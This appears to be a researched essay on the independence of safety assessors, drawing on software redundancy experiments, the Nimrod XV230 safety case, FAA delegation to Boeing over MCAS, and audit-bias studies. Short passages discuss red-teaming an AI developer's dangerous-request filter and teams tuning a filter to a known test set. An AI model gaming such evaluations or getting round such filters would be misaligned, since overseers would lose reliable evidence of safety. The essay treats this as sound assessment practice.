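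Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length but presents the dispute from Knight and Leveson's side. They objected that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed at the same time. Different faults can cause failures on the same input if that input is difficult to handle. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later studied the faults in the 27 programs in more detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990).

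Repeating the experiment with better-controlled programming should have settled the dispute easily, and a NASA-led group came close to doing that. Their paper, Eckhardt and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, examined 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the programmers used methods close to those of the UCLA study, one of Avizienis's former students took part in the analysis, and the group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. That makes the "casual process" objection hard to sustain, at least as an explanation of the main result.

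Extra versions still helped in the 1986 experiment, where groups of three programs failed on average about 0.00004 of the time, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for a single program. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independent failures was false for this problem, so calculations that rely on it overstate reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

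Unlike these student programmers, a safety assessor reviews a finished design. This helps her find slips, but she also reads the author's reasoning, which may lead her to the same mistake. The students were not influenced by each other's reasoning and had no personal interest in another student's program passing. Their errors were therefore correlated almost entirely because of the difficulty of the problem and what programmers commonly know and don't know. Contact with the author could well make an assessor's errors more correlated with the author's.

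The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models write them cheaply. Cost is no longer a serious objection to the method, but shared misunderstandings still are. A company that uses a single model to write a control, check it and generate the tests should expect the same misunderstandings in all three.

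### How much involvement is too much?

Before people assess a control, they can contribute to it in at least four ways: by setting its requirement, advising on the method, designing it, or choosing the test it must pass. What remains for an independent check depends on which of these they did.

Suppose an engineer sets a requirement that the reactor's pressure must never exceed 75 psig. She can independently check whether the shutdown system meets it, because the designers had to find their own way to meet it, but she can't independently check whether 75 is the right limit. The more detailed her requirement, the less she can check independently. If she also specifies the sensor, its location and the pressure that triggers a shutdown, she has done much of the design herself.

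Seemingly harmless advice on method can introduce the same mistake into both the work and the check. If the reviewer recommends a formula for the speed of the reaction and later uses it to repeat the calculation, any error in the formula will affect both results. The four programmers who compared cosines show how reasonable a flawed method can seem. She could still give an independent view by running an experiment or using a different model, provided that someone else examines the method she recommended.

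The person who designed a control cannot certify it. She can verify that the fitters installed the right part. She can also assess other controls at the plant, but only if they don't depend on hers. For example, she could not assess a second shutdown system that reads the same pressure sensor as hers.

Assessors are supposed to choose tests, but this becomes a problem when the team being assessed designs its control to pass the test. Suppose an assessor gives an AI developer's filter team 500 dangerous requests and says the filter passes if it blocks 495 of them. The team will work on those 500. She can then accurately report that the filter passed, but she has also decided what "adequate" means, and nobody has checked that decision. If she keeps the requests secret and writes new ones for each round, a pass is better evidence, though she may still have overlooked a whole kind of attack.

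| Earlier involvement | What she can still check independently | What someone else must check |
|---|---|---|
| Set the requirement | Whether the design meets it | Whether the requirement is right |
| Advised on the method | The result, by a different method | Whether the recommended method is sound |
| Designed the control | Other controls that don't depend on it | Whether this control is adequate |
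| Chose the test it must pass | Whether the control passed | Whether a pass means the control is adequate |

Rules for assessors are often stricter than this table. ONR wants challengers who played no part in developing the decision under review, which would exclude anyone with any of the four kinds of involvement. A notice on Contracts Finder, the British government's procurement site, was for an independent safety auditor on a military air surveillance project. The auditor had to be independent of the project team, its suppliers and its safety support contractors, so a firm that had advised the project on safety could not audit it. Such a rule is easy to enforce because nobody has to decide how much advice is too much, but it also excludes people who could have checked most of the project fairly.

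### The Nimrod safety case

Separate organisations do not guarantee a real check, as the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, showed. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the government's inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the cause was leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

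Three organisations produced the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, according to the review's executive summary, which is reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft, wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

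BAE Systems was reviewing the work of its predecessors, Hawker Siddeley and British Aerospace. Haddon-Cave traced the fire to design flaws from three periods: Hawker Siddeley's original hot-air duct in about 1969, a British Aerospace addition to it in about 1979, and British Aerospace's permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The engineers who wrote the safety case three decades after the first of these changes may have had no part in any of them, but their employer had little to gain from finding that its design was dangerous.

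BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were both, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. Many of the open entries carried only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

QinetiQ could have exposed this by reading the reports. According to Haddon-Cave, it signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of them. The person it sent to the critical handover meeting did not know enough about the case, and it never clarified its own role. The project team had also failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the case. QinetiQ's independence from BAE Systems made no difference, because an assessor who reads nothing misses every flaw. In the formula, the chance that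 both miss a flaw is then the same as the chance that the author misses it.

The project team then signed off BAE Systems' work, rated the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought this plainly wrong. The ratings were part of the safety case, so the team was judging a document that it was also writing. A careful organisation would have separated those roles. The team had also let a relatively junior person manage the task with too little supervision.

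All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a Human Factors 101 article by a safety specialist who met Haddon-Cave during the inquiry, recounts how he described the safety case as archaeology. The people who wrote it dug up old documents to show that the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for ways in which it wasn't. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and nobody considered what that meant for the safety case.

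Shared blind spots explain only part of this failure. Someone had identified the fire hazard and numbered it, so the main problem was that three organisations let it through without a proper assessment. A different mindset might have helped, but so would an adviser who counted the open entries. Haddon-Cave's criticism of the sign-off does not depend on what caused the accident, since H73 needed an assessment whether or not it caused this fire. The cause is uncertain because investigators lost access to most of the wreckage, and Haddon-Cave himself described the source of the fuel only as the most likely one. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records that BAE Systems responded to the review by saying the cause "will never finally be determined".

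Under Haddon-Cave's proposals, the people who know the aircraft would write the safety case, and others would oversee it. He wanted the armed forces to bring safety cases in-house and make them "home-grown", because the ministry had "outsourced its thinking". He also made independence one of his four principles and proposed an independent airworthiness authority. The ministry later made named commanders responsible for the risk to life under its Duty Holder system.

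### What the remedies cost

One option for a company that can't find a fully independent expert is to have people step aside only from the controls they influenced. Suppose a plant has twelve controls and its best process engineer advised on three. She assesses the other nine, and someone else assesses the three. This keeps most of her knowledge in the assessment, but the company has to record who advised on what, including advice given in phone calls that seemed unimportant at the time. Someone also has to examine how the twelve controls work together. If her three controls and four others all rely on the same estimate of how fast the reaction can go, she should step aside from all seven.

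Someone who wrote a control can attend the meeting where it is judged without taking part in the judgement. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee* sets a quorum for the committees that make safety decisions on British defence projects. The quorum includes the design organisation and the person who wrote the safety case report, which makes sense because others will have questions for them. It doesn't include an independent auditor, although a project can add members, so a committee that followed only the minimum could make its decision without hearing from anyone who had checked the case.

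A second assessor helps less than complete independence would suggest. With p = 0.2 and complete independence, adding one would cut the share of flaws that everyone misses from 4% to 0.8%, catching 80% of those left. In the earlier example with easy and hard flaws, the share falls from 8% to 3.2%, so the second assessor catches 60%. That may still be worth a second fee, but choosing someone from elsewhere may not raise the catch rate much. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, every common fault they identified involved programs from both universities. A second assessor with different expertise, such as a chemist alongside a control engineer, is more likely to find different flaws.

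More signatures can also make each person less careful. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ's sign-off could reassure the project team, and BAE Systems' assurances could reassure QinetiQ. A simple precaution is for every assessor to record what she read, what she tested and what she took on trust. QinetiQ would have found it hard to sign such a record. The approver or a regulator can also check it. When AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, submitted a new operational safety case for one of its facilities, an ONR inspector examined both the case and whether it had been independently challenged inside the company.

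Assessors also need the right to commission tests. Without it, they see only the evidence the author chose to collect. An assessor of a chemical-weapons filter might want chemists to spend two weeks trying to get past it, using their own ideas instead of the filter team's examples. The company would have to pay for their time, give them access to the model and possibly delay the launch. It could set a budget in advance to limit requests, as long as the filter team doesn't control it.

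The people who write the tests can still share the author's assumptions. Knight and Leveson suspected that the mistakes programmers commonly make are also common among people who prepare test data. They cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. An assessor can reduce this risk by listing hazards and attacks herself before she reads the author's list. The two lists will mostly overlap, so much of her time will seem wasted, but the items only on hers are the ones the author missed.

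Sometimes independent review isn't possible because the only person who understands a control is the one who wrote it. She should then assess it as thoroughly as she can and label the result a self-assessment in the record. An approver who knows that nobody else has checked the control can ask for a wider safety margin, restrict the system's use or wait until a second expert is available.

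## What happened when Boeing employees certified Boeing aircraft for the regulator?

In delegated certification, a company's employees judge its products on the regulator's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on it for much of its work on airliners. The best-known failure involved Boeing's 737 MAX. Two MAX aircraft crashed after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, one in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA had handed responsibility for safety documents on that software to a group of Boeing employees.

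### How a company comes to act for the FAA

US law has allowed the aviation regulator to delegate some of its work since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA expanded the practice with the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives certification powers to a whole organisation. Boeing received its first ODA in 2009, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel.

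The FAA first decides which regulations a new aircraft must meet and which findings it will delegate. Boeing's design engineers then produce tests and analyses to show that the aircraft complies. A member of the ODA unit, the group of Boeing employees who represent the FAA, decides whether this evidence is good enough. FAA engineers do this for any findings the FAA has kept. The FAA also audits the unit and issues the type certificate, which approves the design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA can let the unit issue airworthiness certificates.

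Boeing selects the unit members, pays them and manages their careers. Under the older system of designated engineering representatives, the FAA appointed each engineer. While performing a delegated function, a unit member is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must also prevent conflicting duties and interference from affecting the work. A unit member who did not work on the design can therefore be technically independent, but her managerial and financial independence depends on Boeing's restraint.

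The FAA had few people overseeing Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported that the unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 people in the unit. Those engineers also had to make the findings that the FAA had kept for itself.

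### MCAS, from design to certificate

The MAX was an updated version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines tended to pitch the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly.

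Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had it. This mattered because the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from an earlier model. Citing an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general, Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that Boeing did not identify MCAS as a significant change, so the FAA did not focus on it. The international team thought the MAX version differed enough from the tanker's to count as novel.

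Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below "catastrophic". It assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem, and it allowed them four seconds to react to a runaway stabiliser. A more severe rating would have required more protection in the design. As built, MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a false reading from that sensor could activate it.

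The international team could not establish that Boeing had any independent group coordinating its safety analyses. Each system team assessed the safety of the system it had designed.

During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, which are part of normal flying. It also increased the most that one activation could move the stabiliser, from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation now lasted about nine seconds instead of two.

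Boeing's safety analysis did not keep up with these changes. Revision C of the software requirements covered only high speeds, and Boeing analysed how that version could fail. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The international team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

Boeing saw no need to revise the assessment when it added low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. It also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, since the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. On the accident flights, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They also faced other alarms, and Boeing's analysis had not adequately considered how a failed sensor might distract them from what the stabiliser was doing.

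The FAA's test pilots knew about the expansion in the summer of 2016, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff but played down its importance. However, Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe it, and it spread the description of MCAS over several documents. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The draft pilot manual also lost its description of MCAS during certification, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully understand the function either.

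At the start of the project, the FAA delegated about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing's unit, and it delegated more as the work went on. It initially kept the system safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers but later delegated those too, so Boeing employees decided whether to accept an analysis that Boeing had written.

The international team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, though the FAA test pilots who knew about the change did not prevent it. An outsider would also have needed better information. After the first crash, FAA staff concluded that an independent reviewer of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked. Their report was still with FAA management when the second aircraft crashed.

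The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had both followed the established certification process. The process therefore allowed a company to change a safety-critical function without updating the safety analysis, and to have its own employees make the compliance findings.

### Pressure on the people who signed

In 2016, during the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its employees who represented the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), prepared by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports these figures. The committee made "conflicted representation" one of its main themes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds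 failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

The survey does not show how often pressure changed a finding. The share who felt pressure could also be too high or too low, because people with a grievance may have been more eager to respond, while people who feared reprisals may not have trusted a survey run by their employer. But the second figure is worrying even if nobody gave in, because the FAA could not correct pressure that nobody reported.

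The international team also saw signs of undue pressure on the engineers in Boeing's unit, and the FAA's oversight office had already required Boeing to correct it. The inspector general cited documented cases in which Boeing managers pressed for a quick finding of compliance "without sufficient time to perform a review". In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases, according to HSToday. In both, the FAA alleged undue pressure or interference, and in one it also alleged that Boeing had set up its ODA improperly.

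Boeing's procedures made it harder for unit members to raise doubts with the FAA. Members first had to try to resolve questions inside the unit. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. An engineer who thought the method itself was wrong had no easy way to tell the FAA privately.

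Unit members could also end up judging their own work. The inspector general recommended that the FAA examine possible conflicts of interest where Boeing engineers assess compliance for the agency and also finalise design details. A former unit member explains in Aviation Week's *FAA ODA ‘Designees’ Need Training* how this can happen without bad intent. Unit members have to be experienced and competent, so managers want their help fixing the company's shortcomings. A member who agrees may then have to approve her own fix.

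The Boeing survey suggests that designees who recognize a flaw may still suffer consequences for reporting it. This weakness is separate from Ladkin's question about confirmation bias among designees, which the survey doesn't resolve.

### The case for delegation

The strongest practical argument for delegation is that the FAA would need far more staff or time to make every finding itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a commentator's defence of the system, compares roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Most aviation authorities delegate for similar reasons. The international team concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

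A shortage of staff forces the FAA to delegate more, but it also leaves fewer people who understand the delegated work, which weakens the supervision that is supposed to make delegation safe. The FAA's Boeing office had two technical specialists for each aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with limited airworthiness experience. The inspector general's investigators found that the office's engineers struggled to balance certification with oversight in a culture driven by certification schedules.

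Even if the FAA can examine only a small part of an aircraft, it doesn't have to delegate everything equally. It could choose to examine new functions that can move the control surfaces without pilot input. With MCAS, the FAA did the opposite and delegated documents it had first kept for its own review. The inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA had still not adopted a risk-based approach to overseeing ODAs.

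Supporters also point out that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. They usually do, and an outsider would need their help to understand it. But that knowledge helps only if it reaches the person making the finding, and knowledge of MCAS was divided among teams and documents. Whistleblowers also told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing engineers with specific technical expertise were not listened to during the certification of the MAX and the 787.

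Christopher Hart, who chaired the international team, credited FAA certification with a major role in aviation's safety record. In the five years before his 2019 letter, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had one passenger death in more than ten years. Delegation was part of the system throughout, so it is evidently compatible with very safe flying.

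The safety record is weaker evidence for the kind of delegation Boeing used on the MAX. Most of the aircraft in that record received their type certificates before Boeing had an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the record, and crashes are so rare that a decline in the quality of certification could go unnoticed for years. POGO's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing* quotes an inspector general's finding that by 2015 one manufacturer was approving about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

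### The 2020 reform and the expert panel

Congress kept delegation but added controls in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve each person whom an airliner manufacturer newly selects for its unit. It also raises penalties and protects communication between unit members and the FAA. A later FAA notice, quoted by AirInsight, defines interference broadly to include harassment, threats, reprisals and other activities that conflict with a unit member's work for the agency.

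Other parts of the Act address weaknesses that the MAX exposed. They require manufacturers to have a safety management system, which is a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks, and require the FAA to pay more attention to how pilots interact with aircraft. The technical rules have been slower to change. The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one on the rule for certifying new versions of old designs.

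Boeing also separated the administration of its ODA from its design engineers and business units in 2021, and gave ODA unit members an ombudsperson in 2022. The Act had ordered an expert review of how such arrangements worked in practice. The review panel began work in March 2023, examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. It produced 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

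The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but thought Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so for them the reorganisation had happened only "on paper".

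Even Boeing's annual audit of its engineering unit members created a conflict of interest. A member's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, helped assess her work for the FAA. A supervisor under pressure to deliver aircraft could therefore help judge someone who had delayed one. The panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing people from outside the ODA from these audits.

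FAA managers could also undermine a designee. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled a designee and the FAA's oversight team without consulting either. Protecting designees from their employer is of limited use if the employer can get FAA managers to overrule them.

The panel found a gap between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees did not know the purpose of Boeing's safety programmes, and interviewees doubted that its main reporting system was anonymous. They preferred to report problems to their managers, but the panel could not confirm that managers recorded and resolved those reports systematically. Managers might also have to investigate reports from their own reporting chain.

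The panel relied mainly on interviews, surveys and documents, so it could not measure how often these problems affected a certification decision. Some employees also mentioned a briefing from Boeing's lawyers before their interviews. But when the panel asked Boeing for measurements showing that its protections for the unit worked, the company provided none. The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it accepted all 53 recommendations. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

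### From the door plug to the return of delegation

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which covers an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. The design was sound if Boeing followed it, so this accident, unlike the MCAS crashes, raised questions about whether each finished aircraft matched its approved design.

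The FAA was already issuing the final airworthiness certificates for these aircraft. It had taken that job back from Boeing for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. Direct government inspection can therefore also fail to catch defects like the missing bolts, since an FAA certificate did not ensure that someone had looked behind the cabin wall.

FAA officials had tried to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again in August 2023. The inspector general later found that they had no objective criteria for doing so. Problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and officials based their case for the 787 on three inspections. The door plug accident stopped the plan. The FAA kept issuing the certificates, ordered inspections of 171 aircraft and capped MAX production at 38 a month until October 2025.

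Unit members still faced pressure more than two years after the reform. The FAA found that, between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a member to approve a MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already decided that the aircraft did not comply. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) reports that Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine, the legal maximum, in January 2026 for this and other violations. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of the accident, said Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of business.

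By then the FAA had begun to return some authority. From 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787 in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) announced that, over eight months, findings on production quality were comparable whichever of the two issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026 the FAA returned the task to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, but continued to inspect and audit the production line.

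Alternating weeks was a much better test than the three inspections of 2023, because the FAA could compare two sets of inspectors on similar aircraft. If Boeing's employees had been much more lenient, the difference should have shown. But they knew that the FAA was comparing them, and their employer wanted the authority back, so they had good reason to be careful. Their behaviour may change now that the comparison has ended. Matching results also can't reveal defects that both groups tend to miss.

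The test provides little evidence about a case like MCAS, because inspectors of a finished aircraft compare it with an approved design, whereas the people who assessed MCAS had to decide whether the design itself was safe. The July decision did not let Boeing alone approve the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10, two further versions of the aircraft. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA in May 2025, and it comes up for renewal again in 2028.

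## What do experiments show about assessors with a stake in the result?

Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them, but an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, included some checks that the auditors were not told about. Polluting plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half the plants in their study and had other engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

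### The Gujarat experiment

The Gujarat High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants in the study paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

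The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants in two regions. Random selection put 233 of them under a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
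- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but the repeat measurements put 59% above it. The auditors also placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80%.

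In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the result doesn't come from more honest auditors signing up for the new arrangement. The evidence for this is good but not overwhelming, because the effect on reported pollution levels was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared these firms using only readings that the colleges had repeated.

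The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The difference between the groups is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings were real, since those plants had a history of violations.

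The experiment can't show which of the reform's four parts worked, because every plant in the new arrangement got all four and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The parts probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get work, whoever paid the fee. And if nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could bribe the auditor it had been assigned.

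Some evidence exists on individual parts of the new arrangement, though it doesn't come from random assignment. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants in the new arrangement rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to other plants, which suggests that accuracy pay helped. Higher income alone can't explain the change in reporting, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra money in both.

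The same economists also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution, and reported preliminary results to a funder in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Doubling inspections from about two a year to four led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and a penalty.

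Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 assign auditors at random and bar them from projects they have consulted on, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, but the rules leave the payment of auditors to later government guidelines. The Gujarat experiment did not test rules against self-review, such as the ban on auditing projects one has consulted on.

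### Inspectors who compete for customers

A customer who can easily go elsewhere has power over an inspector even when the price is fixed. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state sets the price of a test, but garages can still compete on leniency. They have a reason to do so, because a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year and may take profitable repair work elsewhere.

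Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjustments for the car and the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor turned roughly one failure in a hundred into a pass.

Garages choose where to open, so this was not an experiment, and busy areas might have better-maintained cars or more skilful mechanics. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for cases where competition shouldn't matter. At 442 facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as police cars, pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages and, if anything, fell. Extra competitors also had almost no effect on the pass rates of cars from 2001 or later, for which stricter test rules made a common form of cheating harder. The effect of competition was about four times as strong for garages in their first year, which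 had few regular customers and a high risk of closing. These comparisons make competition for customers the most convincing explanation.

An inspector can also adjust to a new standard faster than the thing being inspected. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

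Assessors of industrial safety or AI models also depend on repeat business. A new assessment firm with one large client is more like a new garage than an established one. Adding a competing firm may make all the firms more lenient, unless someone other than the client chooses the assessor.

### Bias in private estimates

Some of Gujarat's auditors must have known their numbers were false. But an engineer judging whether a relief valve is big enough may be sincere and still lean towards the answer her client wants. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested for this bias.

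The first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. No money was at stake, and the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, which probably made the auditors more careful. On the other hand, when they gave their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

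In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. The advisers first made recommendations to their clients. They then privately estimated the company's value for the researchers, who paid a bonus if the estimate was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had set. Although the advisers had nothing to gain from helping their clients at this point, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

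The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of the client's gain, and some could earn more if the client chose to reward them afterwards. A third experiment, with another 112 people and only fixed fees, found a similar gap between the two sides, whether or not the advisers had met their clients. But each experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six conditions, so it could have missed a moderate effect of pay or personal contact.

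These results suggest that a central pool, which some people now propose for AI evaluators, would not remove every source of bias. It stops an assessor from losing money over an unfavourable report, but does less if she already sees herself as part of the client's team. Penalties have the same limitation, as Moore and colleagues point out, because people can't easily correct a bias they underestimate. Random assignment may help more, since the assessor has no client to win over.

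The advisers' earlier recommendations may also have influenced their private estimates, since they had already argued for a high or a low price. An assessor who advised on a design is in a similar situation, but the experiments did not separate the effect of having taken a position from the effect of having a client.

### When the auditor also sells advice

Accounting firms often sell tax advice and other services to companies whose accounts they audit. The fees give them more reason to please the client, but the work also teaches them about the business, which could help them find errors. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a statistical synthesis of studies comparing many companies, finds the evidence on which effect is stronger inconclusive. *Determinants and consequences of auditor‐provided tax services*, a review, reports that American studies support the benefit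 from shared knowledge, while results from other countries are mixed. It also finds that investors react badly to such tax services in uncertain periods, so the arrangement can damage trust even when the audits are sound.

One reason for the disagreement is that companies choose which services to buy. A well-run company might buy more tax advice and also keep better accounts. Another is that nobody audits the same company again a week later, so researchers have no equivalent of the repeat measurements in Gujarat and must judge audit quality from indirect signs.

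The international code's ban on certain services for auditors of listed companies therefore has less evidence behind it than its strictness suggests. But the mixed results don't show that the ban is mistaken, because much of this research measures fees, which don't show whether auditors are checking their own work. An auditor paid a large fee for tax advice may not be, while one who did a small job designing the client's accounting software would be.

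### People who review their own work

Most of these studies vary who pays, chooses or employs the assessor, but not whether she is assessing her own work, which is what matters for an engineer who helped design a control. Few controlled studies address that question. Accounting researchers took it up in the 1980s, when *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors* (Plumlee, 1985) examined the effects of memory and bias.

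In the most direct test, *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design?*, Church and Schneider examined whether internal auditors would be reluctant to find fault with a control system they had helped design. Contrary to the usual assumption, the auditors stayed objective.

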